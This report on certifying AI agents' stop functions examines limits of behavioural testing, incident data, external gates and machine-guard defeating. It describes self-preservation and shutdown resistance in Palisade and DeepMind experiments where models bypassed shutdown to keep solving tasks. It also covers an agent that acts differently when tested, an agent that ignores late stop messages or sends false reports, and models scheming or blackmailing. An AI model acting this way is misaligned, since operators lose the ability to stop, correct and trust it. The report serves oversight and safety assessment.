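Even a generous programme of trials covers only some of the situations in which the system will work. Let C be the set of contexts in which a stop instruction can arrive, where a context includes the task, how far the work has got, the wording of the message and whatever else might affect the response. Let T be the contexts that the assessor tests. Write s(c) = 1 if system s stops in context c, and s(c) = 0 if it does not. The system passes when

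s(c) = 1 for every c in T.

A second system s′ could behave exactly like s throughout T but have s′(d) = 0 for some context d that is in C but not in T. It would also pass, with an identical test record. The record supports the claim that the system stops in T, but the assessor cannot tell from it whether the system is s or s′. In the acceptance test, T contained twenty early messages, A was s, B was s′, and d was any message that arrived near the end of a repair, so running the same twenty trials a thousand times would not have distinguished A from B.

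Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a version of this for systems that can respond to signs of being tested. Such a system acts on the history of the interaction and on a signal correlated with the test, such as a typical phrase in the prompt. If two systems act alike for every history and signal that occur in the test, they produce any given set of test results with the same probability, so no rule based only on those results can tell them apart better than chance. The signal makes the assessor's position worse because a system may stop at one point in a task during the test but carry on at the same point in daily use, where the signal is different. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional: it applies if the possible systems include a rival that matches the first in this way.

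A small example in the same paper shows that a system can pass a test and fail in use without any intent to deceive. An agent crosses a grid that contains deadly lava tiles. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts but only half the time in use. One imagined agent avoids the lava everywhere. Another relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them, and a third deliberately takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. All three can pass the test, so an assessor who sees only the results cannot tell them apart.

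The argument has force only where the assessor has no independent reason to exclude the rival system. Nobody has tested a car's brakes on every road, but people trust them because they know enough about friction and hydraulics to rule out a brake that works at 50 and 70 kilometres an hour but not at 60. Assessors often have a similar reason to trust conventional software. If the harness withdraws B's tools on receiving a stop message, and the code that does this does not depend on the state of the repair, then a late message will work like an early one. Nobody can yet predict a language model's future responses from its parameters in this way.

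Another remedy is to make the test resemble use. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any given action can differ between test and use by at most

√(2I),

where I is the information that the system's observations carry about which of the two it is in, assuming that both are equally likely beforehand. If I is 0.02 nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, the limit is 0.2. A system that always stopped in the test could then fail to stop up to 20 per cent of the time in use. For B, the progress of the repair is itself such an observation. An assessor can make it uninformative by sending messages at times drawn from real operating records, though other differences between test and use will remain.

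The table shows how the argument applies to the three kinds of failure. "Finds" means the check can reveal the failure in the places and contexts the assessor examines.

| Check | Undermining | Routing around | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites and control points | Finds a stop that is missing or disconnected | Finds known places where work could continue | Finds nothing |
| Permissions | Finds that the agent could disable the stop | Finds credentials that would outlive the session | Finds nothing |
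| Stop in each operating state | Finds a stop disabled before the trial, but not one disabled later | Misses it, because the session ends as specified | Finds B if "finishing a repair" is on the list of states |
| Time to the last effect | Finds a stop that has become slower | Finds late effects in the services under observation | Finds B's extra lines if the message comes late enough |
| Safe state and side effects | Finds damage that would make the next stop fail | Finds changes made after the halt | Finds false reports made during the trial |
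| Continuing activity | Finds nothing about the stop itself | Finds timers and delegated jobs | Misses an agent that starts them only in daily use |

None of the six checks would reveal an agent that talks its operator out of pressing stop, because the assessor presses it whatever the agent says. The limiting argument applies least to the permissions check. If the operating system prevents B's account from deleting a file, B cannot delete it in any context, tested or not, unless it bypasses the operating system.

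### How often the stop is missing

The gaming column contains nothing on existence checks, but actual incidents give a strong reason to carry them out. Perez studied the 1,480 incidents in the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400. For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, whether a stop had been feasible, and what, if anything, stopped the system. Perez then resolved their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental.

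Of the remaining 1,213 incidents, no stop was used in 972, or about 80 per cent. In 340 of those a stop was available but nobody used it, and in the other 632 a stop was possible but absent. Perez attributed 506 of the 632 absences to missing legal or institutional authority and the other 126 to missing technology. Technology was more often what was missing, however, in cases involving agentic systems (30 of 35) and physical harms (51 of 64).

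Only 32 of the 241 stops that occurred were technical stops built into the system. The rest came from infrastructure providers, courts, agencies and companies withdrawing their own products. An assessor who examines only the built-in stop will miss the most common way harmful systems are stopped, so the list of control points should include the people who can withdraw the product and a way to reach them at night.

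Resistance is rare in the data. Perez's two cases are a robotaxi that drove away from a police officer who had stopped it, and the chatbot Grok, which resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it after it began inserting a political topic into unrelated answers. This suggests that, so far, an assessor is much more likely to find a missing or unused stop than a system that resists a working one. But a system that evaded its stop without anyone noticing would not be in the database.

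The study has other limits that bear on a certificate. The database records reported incidents, and a stop that prevented harm is unlikely to make the news. The coding rules do not count a withdrawal after the harm is complete, so a security robot that bumped into a child in a shopping mall and resumed its patrol is coded as "no stop", although the mall withdrew its robots within days. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents and on feasibility in about 60 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 for the first judgement and 0.32 for the second. Perez also re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

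The finding about agentic systems needs the most caution. It comes from a breakdown that Perez had not planned in advance, and it relies on the models' judgements of autonomy. The models agreed less often on autonomy than on what had stopped the system. Of the 30 agentic cases with missing technology, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. Those six cases are weak evidence of how many coding agents lack a working stop. Agentic systems were also stopped more often than non-agentic ones, in 32 per cent of incidents compared with 18 per cent.

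Even so, the data support the modest conclusion that confirming a usable stop exists is worth the small effort it takes. Perez would legally require whoever controls one of the six sites to maintain the capacity to stop the system there and to use it when ordered. A plan agreed before deployment would bind every party whose cooperation the stop requires. For B, those parties include the company that rents out the server and the developer that runs the model. A certifier could ask for the plan before any law requires it.

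### Stops that do not need the system's cooperation

If an external stop makes resistance harmless, an assessor could skip the rest of the tests. Engineers treat dangerous machinery this way, and they don't test whether an escalator, for example, would resist being stopped. Under ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, a single human action must start the stop, and the stop "shall override all other functions".

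Process plants also use separate layers of protection. Perez describes these as running from the operator's response to an alarm, through automatic shutdown, to relief valves and physical containment, so that one layer covers failures that another may miss. The automatic layer has sensors, logic and valves that bring the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. Engineers commonly design it so that a loss of power or signal also leads to that state. A designer could do the same for B with credentials that expire every ten minutes unless a program outside B's reach renews them. If the connection failed or an operator declined to renew them, B would lose access to its tools.

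Khan built something close to this called SoundGate, a small program outside the agent framework that checks every action with side effects before it happens. It holds actions while a person decides, blocks those the person rejects, prevents repeats after a restart and refuses any that arrive after cancellation. In Khan's tests, it blocked every violation found in the six frameworks, let legitimate actions through and added about a millisecond to each write. For actions that pass through such a gate, resistance does not matter, and the assessor can test the gate without predicting what B will do.

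Khan's guarantee holds only if every action with side effects goes through the gate, which is difficult to establish with distributed agents. The gate's network controls do not cover shared files or messages between programs on one machine, which need separate restrictions. A gate around B also does not control the test service, which started its work on B's request but uses its own account. An assessor can test the gate thoroughly and still miss a path around it, so the assessor still needs the inventory of sites.

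Credentials raise a similar difficulty. If B has copied an access key into a scheduled job or created a second account, cutting off the harness leaves both usable. The owner of each service has to revoke them, and several firms may be involved. Perez points out that even at a single site, the permissions needed for a lasting halt may belong to different parties. Short-lived keys help if the agent cannot issue new ones. Here the stop's independence depends on what the agent did before anyone pressed the button, not on the button's design.

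Separation can also fail when both layers are software. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that was built to reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. The case shows why an assessor should check who can reprogram a supposedly independent stop and over which connection. People wrote Triton, so it is not evidence that AI agents will do the same.

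Someone also has to know that there is something to stop. Perez recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face halted the intrusion with its own defences but did not know where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later.

People who know a stop is needed may still fail to act, even when no machine is trying to dissuade them. At a station near Boston in February 2026, riders walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the emergency buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Trained pilots are required to abandon an unstable landing approach and go around, but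 they do so in only about 3 per cent of cases.

An agent can make it harder for the operator to decide whether to stop it, because the operator may learn about its work mainly from its own messages. If B reports that the repair is going well, or gives the false warning about corrupted files, the operator may not use the stop, even if the stop is entirely separate from B. The assessor should therefore check that both the switch and the operator's source of information are separate from the agent. For B, this means that the operator can view the repository's own change log on a screen that B cannot write to.

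## How certified machine guards come to be defeated

An assessor who has inspected B's stop knows that it worked that day. Whether it still works a year later depends on what people, and B, do in the meantime. AI agents are too new to provide much evidence about this, but factory machines have a longer history, and people often disable their safeguards after the machine passes its assessment.

A guard is a physical barrier between a person and the dangerous part of a machine. It can be fixed, like a fence or a bolted cover, or movable, like the door of a lathe. An interlock prevents the machine from running in a dangerous state, for example while the door is open. Some protective devices work without a barrier, such as a light curtain, which stops the machine when someone reaches through its beams. Defeating a safeguard means making it ineffective, temporarily or permanently.

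EU machinery law requires that safeguards not be easy to bypass or disable. *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), tells manufacturers to consider foreseeable defeat of safeguards when they design a machine. The main standard on interlocks is ISO 14119, whose third edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024). The 2021 draft of that edition has a clause on minimising the motivation to defeat interlocks. By contrast, Article 14 of the AI Act requires a stop but does not tell designers to consider why anyone might want to get around it.

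### How often people defeat safeguards

*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reported the first large study of the problem, which covered German metalworking firms. HVBG, the federation of accident insurers that later became part of DGUV, published it. The study asked 940 people in 2004 to estimate what share of the safeguards in the firms they knew was out of action. About 65 per cent of them were inspectors or safety professionals, and the rest were course participants from operations and management. The average estimate was just under 37 per cent, which *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) divides into 14 per cent permanently and 23 per cent temporarily defeated. Safety professionals who worked inside the firms gave a lower estimate, just under a third.

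Later accounts disagree about whether the 37 per cent is a share of machines or of safeguards. DGUV's press release on the study gives it as a share of stationary industrial machines, but Apfeld and colleagues counted safeguards. The two shares can differ widely. If ten machines have four safeguards each and 15 of the 40 are defeated, that is 37.5 per cent of the safeguards, but the share of machines affected could be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent.

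DGUV's research institute, IFA, studied the question again between 2020 and 2022, surveying 839 people in many industries, most of them safety professionals. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2 per cent of machines, temporarily for a particular task on 17.2 per cent and permanently on 10 per cent. Estimates varied widely between respondents and between sectors. Permanent defeating is especially dangerous because it also exposes people who do not know about it.

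Both headline figures are averages of people's estimates, and nobody checked them by counting machines. IFA recruited its respondents through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media advertising, so they selected themselves. The figures could be too high if people who have seen a bad case are more willing to answer. They could also be too low, because safety officers may never see the defeated guards that workers restore before each visit.

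The difference of about ten points between the earlier figure (37 per cent) and the later one (27.2 per cent) also does not measure a decline in defeating, because the earlier figure counts safeguards in metalworking and the later one counts machines across industries. For wood and metal firms, the part of the newer survey closest to the 2006 sample, the estimate was 39.6 per cent of machines. However, about 57 per cent of respondents believed that defeating had become less common over the previous decade, while 18.5 per cent believed it had become more common. Otto (2022) still describes the 2006 study as the only systematic investigation of the subject in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, an IFA information sheet on the newer survey.

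The survey's breakdown by company size needs particular caution because one of its claims cannot be right. DGUV says that every respondent who would accept defeating a guard, at least in exceptional cases, works in a firm with fewer than 50 employees. These respondents make up 18.6 per cent of the sample, but only 14 per cent came from firms of that size.

### Who defeats them, and why

For the 2006 study, inspectors also documented 202 cases in metalworking plants that they had found on routine visits or that staff had pointed out. The person who had defeated the safeguard was usually the machine's operator. When inspectors asked what they gained, operators most often cited faster work (23 per cent), followed by being able to watch the process (12 per cent). In more than 9 per cent of cases, the work required defeating the safeguard. Of the machines on which someone had defeated a safeguard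 for automatic operation or for setting up, about 30 to 40 per cent offered no safe way to do the job with the safeguard in place.

The newer survey shows a similar pattern. When asked which tasks most often lead people to defeat safeguards, 63.3 per cent of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance, 52.1 per cent named setting up, and 51.1 per cent named repair. In each of these tasks, a worker often needs to see a part move, and a closed guard gets in the way. Movable guards, which workers have to open and close, were the most frequent target. About 45 per cent of respondents reported that people defeated these guards frequently or permanently, compared with 15 per cent for protective devices such as light curtains, which hinder the work less.

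On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), inspectors rated the hazard from the tampering at 4.23 on average, while operators rated it at 2.53. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to experience, since every uneventful day makes a defeated guard seem more harmless. That may also explain why, in 69 per cent of cases, people who defeated a safeguard for one task left it defeated during normal automatic running.

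Most of this tampering took little effort, about 12 minutes on average, and respondents thought 90 per cent of cases were quick to reverse. Apfeld and colleagues point out that being able to reverse it quickly makes the decision to tamper easier, because an operator can restore the safeguard before an inspection. An inspector making an existence check would then find it in place and working.

Managers often know that guards are being defeated. In the IFA survey, 50.7 per cent of respondents reported a case in which a superior was aware of it, and only 16.9 per cent gave a clear "no". In DGUV's comparison of firms, respondents put the share of affected machines at 33 per cent where managers tolerate defeating and 22.9 per cent where they do not. They put the share of firms that had had an accident at 36.8 and 17.9 per cent respectively.

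DGUV takes these differences as evidence of managers' influence. This is plausible, but a superior is more likely to have come across a defeated safeguard in a firm that has many of them, so some difference would appear even if managers had no influence. DGUV also assumes that superiors who knew of a defeated safeguard tolerated it, although some may have ordered the guard back into use.

Manufacturers' own staff also defeat guards. In the newer survey, 21.3 per cent of respondents had experienced this, most often during installation, test runs and commissioning. In 19 of the 202 older cases, the manufacturer's installers or service staff had shown the customer that the guard could be defeated, and in ten the manufacturer had supplied the means. If the manufacturer disables a guard, customers may reasonably conclude that the machine is safe to run without it.

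About half of the machines in the 202 cases carried a CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that its product meets EU requirements, usually made without an outside certifier. The press release overstates the report's figures when it describes the "great majority" of the machines as recent and CE-marked, since 58 per cent dated from 1995 or later. The cases show that guards on CE-marked machines can still be defeated. They don't show whether this happens less often than on unmarked machines, because that depends on how many of the plants' other machines had the mark.

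The number of injuries caused by defeated safeguards is uncertain. The 202 machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near accidents, but Apfeld and colleagues caution that the tampering was not necessarily the only cause. In the IFA survey, 25.7 per cent of respondents knew of an accident caused by defeating at a firm where they worked or advised, and another 27.1 per cent knew of a near accident. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item on the survey, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to defeated safeguards, but none of the survey's sixteen questions covered the number of injuries. The figure may come from an earlier estimate of more than 10,000 accidents and eight deaths in 2008, which Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah cite in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020). When HVBG began its study, the insurers' accident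 statistics had no code for defeating, so any such total was an estimate.

### Assessing the incentive

ISO 14119 includes a method for estimating, before a machine is in use, how much people would gain by defeating its safeguards. IFA developed the method and describes it in DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011). For each safeguard, someone familiar with the machine lists the tasks people do on it. For each task, they first check whether the operating mode in use permits it and whether people can do it without defeating the safeguard. If either answer is no, the incentive to defeat the safeguard is high.

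If both answers are yes, the assessor imagines the machine without the safeguard and rates each possible benefit as none (0), slight (+) or clear (++). Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster from a maker of safety equipment, reproduces a version of the standard's table with eleven benefits, including speed, precision, visibility, less walking and fewer interruptions. The incentive is low if every rating is 0 and "present" if any is + or ++.

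Suppose a machine wraps biscuits behind an interlocked door, and the task is to clear a jam. Opening the door stops the machine, and restarting it takes three minutes. With ten jams in a shift, the operator loses half an hour. The task is permitted and possible with the interlock working, so the assessor next considers the benefits of defeating it. Without the interlock, the operator could clear the jam much faster (++), would not have to interrupt production (++) and could see slightly better where the film had caught (+). These benefits give the operator an incentive to defeat the interlock. The table also covers two other tasks behind the same door.

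| | Clearing a jam | Changing the film reel | Aligning the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted in this operating mode? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Possible without defeating the interlock? | Yes | Yes | No: the operator has to watch the film move up close |
| Faster work | ++ | 0 | Not rated |
| Fewer interruptions | ++ | 0 | Not rated |
| Better view | + | 0 | Not rated |
| Other benefits | 0 | 0 | Not rated |
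| Incentive to defeat | Present | Low | High |

The interlock's overall rating is the worst of the three, which is high. IFA does not allow averaging, because people who defeat a safeguard for one task may not restore it for the others. A machine with a high rating fails the essential requirements of EU law, and the manufacturer may not give it a CE mark. The remedy here is to add another operating mode, in which the film moves slowly forward with the door open while the operator holds a button.

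On Pilz's flow chart, the designer first tries to remove or reduce the incentive to defeat the guard by changing the design or adding an operating mode, and makes defeating it harder only where that is impossible. For the jams, the designer could cut the restart from three minutes to twenty seconds, so that the operator would lose little more than three minutes a shift to ten jams. The rating would still be "present", because a single + counts the same as several ++. The method can identify where an incentive exists, but it is too coarse to measure how much the machine has improved.

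It also does not predict whether anyone will defeat the interlock. IFA acknowledges that this depends partly on how much the obstacle bothers individual workers and whether the firm tolerates tampering. Haghighi and colleagues therefore tested a broader tool for machines already in use. It lists 72 possible incentives to bypass safeguards, covering ergonomics, productivity, the machine and its safeguards, workers' behaviour and the company's culture. Five safety practitioners applied it to 37 activities on 18 machines in four Quebec plants and found that workers bypassed safeguards in 20 of them. This does not measure how common bypassing is, because the practitioners chose machines and activities where they knew it happened or thought it could.

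The incentive to bypass a guard depended heavily on the activity. On a wire-drawing machine, the practitioners rated the probability that the same interlocked guard would be bypassed as "moderate" when someone inspected the wire, but "significant" when someone dismantled, adjusted or cleaned the machine. An assessor who had looked only at inspection would have missed that workers already bypassed the guard when dismantling, adjusting or cleaning the machine.

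Haghighi and colleagues report 82 per cent satisfaction with the tool. This figure is the average share of "yes" answers that the firms gave to a short questionnaire about it, not the share of predictions that came true. The study could hardly have tested predictions, because the practitioners first recorded whether workers already bypassed each safeguard. In the published results, every safeguard that workers bypassed has a "significant" or "high" probability, and every other one is "moderate" or "low". The tool is useful for listing reasons for bypassing and deciding which to tackle first, but nobody has yet shown that it can predict which safeguards workers will defeat.

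### Start-up tests and monitoring

A start-up test is meant to detect guards that have been defeated after the machine is in use. In Engineering Update's *How to prevent operator bypass*, David Dearden of Euchner UK describes a control system that requires someone to open and close every guard at the start of each shift. If the system does not register the movement, somebody has probably disabled the interlock. Dearden says the test's main limit is that an operator can restore the interlock for the test and defeat it again afterwards, but still calls such tests "surprisingly effective" as a deterrent. The article gives no figures to support this, and Dearden's company sells interlocks.

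How well a start-up test deters tampering probably depends on what the operator stands to gain. If restoring and defeating the biscuit machine's interlock takes 15 minutes a shift, the operator still saves time while jams take up half an hour. Once the faster restart reduces that loss to three minutes, tampering takes more time than it saves. A start-up test therefore seems most useful on a machine whose designer has already reduced the incentive to tamper.

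DGUV's guide for manufacturers also recommends that, where appropriate, the control system monitor safeguards while the machine is running and compare their position with the stage of the process. On the biscuit machine, nobody can change the film reel without opening the door. If the system detects a new reel but no door movement, something is wrong with the interlock, whatever it registered at the start of the shift. This check is harder to prepare for than an announced test because it takes place during ordinary work. It still misses tampering during tasks that leave no comparable sign for the system to detect.

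A daily stop test would do little to reveal B's habit, because B would obey a stop message at the start of each session and still finish nearly complete repairs despite a stop message in the afternoon. The repository's change log would be more informative, because it records anything B writes after a genuine stop message.

### What carries over to AI agents

In a factory, people defeat the guard and the machine plays no part, so the surveys apply most directly to the people around an AI agent. If B asks for approval forty times a day, its operators have much the same reason to switch off the requests as the biscuit worker has to defeat the door, and a manager under pressure to deliver may let them. The supplier's engineers may already have switched them off to get through a demonstration. All of this can happen without B resisting, and an assessor who tests only the model will miss it.

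Comparing B itself with the worker is more speculative. Both get past an obstacle to an unfinished task, and some AI models have also carried on with a task after a stop request in tests, but the surveys provide no estimate of how often agents do this. Workers defeat guards to save effort, meet targets or see what they are doing, and can usually explain this when asked. Whether training gives a model comparable motives is a separate question, and an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weaker evidence than an operator's. The comparison is still a reason to look for trouble where stopping is most disruptive.

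A guard and a stop also have different purposes. The designer of the biscuit machine can add a slow mode that lets the worker finish the job safely, which removes the reason to defeat the guard. An operator who stops B may want the job left unfinished because the repair is wrong. In that case, no design can let B both finish the repair and obey. A designer can still reduce what B loses by stopping, for example by saving B's work so that it can resume later, or by not counting an interrupted repair as a failure when training or scoring the agent.

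The incentive method can help an assessor choose when to send test messages. The assessor would ask what B loses by stopping in each of its five working states. Stopping while reading code loses B almost nothing, but stopping while finishing a repair loses it a nearly completed task, so most of the trials belong in the repair state. IFA's rule against averaging is also worth adopting. If B stopped in every trial in four states and in none in the fifth, equal numbers of trials would give it an overall score of 80 per cent, which would hide that its operator cannot stop it in the fifth state.

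People who use the system should take part in this assessment. IFA wants someone familiar with the machine to answer the questions, and Haghighi and colleagues warn that the results would be subjective if safety practitioners worked alone, because they do not operate the machines. A developer who supervises B every day would probably know that stop messages tend to come when a repair is about to go wrong, but the supplier's test engineer may not know this.

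Faults are in one respect easier to assess in an AI system than in the use of a machine guard. Two workers at identical machines may treat the guard differently, but copies of B that run the same model in the same harness share the same tendencies, so a fault in one copy gives the assessor reason to suspect it in all of them. However, an update can also introduce a new tendency in every copy at once.

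Assessors could also follow the machinery sector in monitoring products after sale. German manufacturers have a legal duty to monitor how customers use their machines, and DGUV wants them to look for defeated safeguards and tell their designers what they learn. It also tells manufacturers to instruct service staff not to defeat safeguards and to have them check that every safeguard is in place after maintenance. B's supplier could do the same by recording when anyone switches off approvals or changes the stop function, and reporting these changes to the certifier. The certificate could then list the settings it covers and lapse when someone changes them.

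## Staged tests of whether AI models resist shutdown

The surveys of machine guards help an assessor predict when people might disable B's stop, but not whether the model inside B would interfere with it. To investigate that, researchers give a model a task, warn it partway through that it is about to be shut down, and leave it a way to prevent the shutdown. In several of these tests, models interfered at very high rates, and researchers disagree about why.

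### The parts of a staged test

A staged test gives the model a task, so that it has something to lose by stopping, and a notice that a shutdown is coming. It also gives the model an opportunity to interfere, such as access to files that the shutdown depends on. A scoring rule defines which actions count as resistance.

A shutdown test is easy to pass if it lacks an unfinished task, a warning of the shutdown or an opportunity to interfere. A model with no unfinished work has little reason to carry on, a model without warning has no time to react, and a model that cannot reach the stop function cannot tamper with it. If an assessor has just confirmed that B's account cannot alter its stop function, a test for tampering requires access that B does not have. One solution is to test a copy of B with looser permissions. If the copy interferes, only the permissions protect the real B's stop function,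 and the assessor should check them again after every change to the server.

The scoring rule can change the result even when the behaviour is the same. Suppose a model receives a shutdown notice, saves its notes, looks through the project folder and then lets the shutdown happen. It passes if only successful interference counts as resistance, but fails if the rule requires immediate compliance. Researchers have used both rules on versions of the best-known staged test, so its published resistance rates are not always comparable.

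### The Palisade study

That test comes from the research group Palisade Research. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. They first reported the results in September 2025. Each model had to solve a few simple maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it received a notice that the next use of the command would shut the machine down. A compliant model would use the command anyway and lose the chance to finish. A model counted as resisting if it bypassed the shutdown and went on to later problems.

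According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when the prompt did not mention allowing it. In an earlier round of Palisade's experiments, published in July 2025, o3 interfered with shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, while Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never did.

The shutdown mechanism worked, and it stopped any model that let it run. An assessor who triggered it by hand would have recorded a pass, and one who checked only that it existed would have found it present and documented. This is the study's most useful result for a certifier, because it confirms by observation that a system can resist a working stop mechanism, however common or rare that behaviour is elsewhere.

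Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown, placing the instruction either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the text a developer uses to configure a model before any user writes to it. Models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt. OpenAI trains its models to give the developer's instructions priority, so the instruction should have been more effective there. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade called the result surprising and had no explanation for it.

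The position of the instruction probably also explains an apparent contradiction in the published figures. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter wording, while Thorstad reports that the strictest wording cut it to 2 per cent. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message, while the 97 per cent figure is probably for instructions in the system prompt. If so, moving an instruction can matter as much as rewording it. B's supplier would naturally put "stop when the operator tells you to" in the system prompt, so an assessor who typed it into the user's message would not be testing the product as supplied.

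Perez concludes from these results that even a firmly worded instruction is only one of the factors that influence a model's behavior. That is a good argument for an external stop, but wording still matters, since the right wording removed nearly all of the resistance in some models.

### Were the instructions ambiguous?

The simplest explanation is that the models had conflicting orders to solve all the problems and to accept a shutdown that made this impossible. If ambiguity is the cause, clearer instructions should remove the resistance. Palisade tried several wordings, from a polite request to a command in capitals that "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

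Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team used the stricter scoring rule, which counted anything except immediately fetching the next problem as a failure. It then wrote its own clarification, which put shutdown above every other instruction and told the model to keep fetching problems. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, a participant tried both groups' prompts on OpenAI's o4-mini in Palisade's set-up.

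| Model | Instruction about shutdown | Tested by | What counted as failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Allow it | Schlatter and colleagues | Bypassing the shutdown | 0% |
| o3 | Allow it | Schlatter and colleagues | Bypassing the shutdown | 2% |
| Grok 4 | Allow it | Schlatter and colleagues | Bypassing the shutdown | 72% |
| Grok 4 | Allow it even if it interferes with the task | Schlatter and colleagues | Bypassing the shutdown | 67% |
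| Grok 4 | Allow it above any other instruction | Schlatter and colleagues | Bypassing the shutdown | 2% |
| o4-mini | Allow it even if the task is unfinished | Schlatter and colleagues | Bypassing the shutdown | 23.4% |
| o4-mini | The same | BlueDot | Bypassing the shutdown | About 15% |
| o4-mini | DeepMind's clarification | BlueDot | Bypassing the shutdown | 0 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Google DeepMind | Anything but immediate compliance | 93% |
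| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Allow it | Google DeepMind | Anything but immediate compliance | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepMind's clarification | Google DeepMind | Anything but immediate compliance | 0 of 1,000 |

DeepMind's clarification also produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini. These results suggest that ambiguity explains much of the resistance, but the 93 per cent figure for Gemini includes runs in which the model only tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, which Palisade would not have counted. Gemini also sometimes stopped issuing commands, apparently to accept the shutdown, and the strict rule counted this as a failure too. Part of the clarification's success may therefore come from telling the model what the testers meant by complying. The BlueDot project changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions at the same time, so it cannot show which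 change mattered.

Palisade replied that clearer wording often reduces resistance without eliminating it. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* also quotes the group as saying that models in the real world "will often face conflicting instructions". Palisade's reply seems right for a certifier's purposes. Its middle wording told models to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, which most people would find clear enough, and an operator who needs to stop B in a hurry will not first write out which instructions take priority. If B stops reliably only when a particular paragraph is in its system prompt, that paragraph belongs among the settings the certificate covers.

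### Task completion or self-preservation?

Resistance may also come from training. Developers train many current models by rewarding correct answers to problems whose answers can be checked, and a model trained this way may learn to get around whatever prevents it from finishing, including a shutdown. This is compatible with the first explanation, because a model that leans towards finishing would resolve an ambiguous instruction in favour of the task. But if ambiguity is the whole cause, resistance should disappear when the instruction is clear, even if the work is unfinished. It nearly did in GPT-5 and o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's codex-mini interfered in 47 per cent of an earlier set of runs with similar wording.

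If self-preservation explains the resistance, a model acts to keep itself running whether or not it has work to do. DeepMind's team tested this by sending the shutdown instruction after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini in all 500 runs each. The models also complied every time when the team kept the clear ranking of instructions but told them they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model.

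Palisade's own results are more mixed. When the prompt warned that the machine held the only copy of the model, which would never run again after a shutdown, resistance rose substantially in every model tested with that warning. Changing "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down" reduced resistance in o3 but not in the others. The warning about the only copy is so implausible that models may have treated it as fiction. The experiments are consistent with a weak tendency towards self-preservation, but task completion explains more of the evidence. Palisade did not attribute its results to a survival drive.

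Asking the models does not establish why they interfered. Many answered that they needed to finish their tasks, but some reported being told to override the shutdown when they had been told not to. Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown notice might be part of a puzzle it had to solve, so some of the resistance may be a product of the test.

An assessor can fail a system without knowing why it resisted shutdown, but the cause affects both the remedy and what to test next. If the instructions were ambiguous, the remedy is to clarify them. If the system has learned a habit of finishing its tasks, it needs retraining or an external stop, and further tests should include shutdown messages that arrive while work is incomplete. B's behavior fits this pattern, and B would pass any test in which the message arrived after it had submitted the repair. Self-preservation would be more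 worrying because it could lead an agent to resist even when it had no work left.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to read much into the Palisade study: the models could not cause significant harm, the study used a single task, the problem was largely confined to one of the thirteen models, and clearer instructions weakened the results. These are sound objections to treating the study as evidence of existential risk, but they matter less to a certifier. A coding agent can fail a stop requirement without being able to cause a catastrophe. A certificate also covers only one product, so the better results of the other twelve models matter little to someone buying an agent built on Grok 4.

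### Prompts that stress the goal

The ambiguity dispute concerns one set of maths problems, but in March 2026 Google DeepMind published research that raised a similar doubt about a wider group of tests, including ones in which models resorted to blackmail. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the researchers traced much of the misbehaviour to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such language, the risk of a model scheming or committing sabotage to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. The researchers added that companies' real prompts almost never contain such language.

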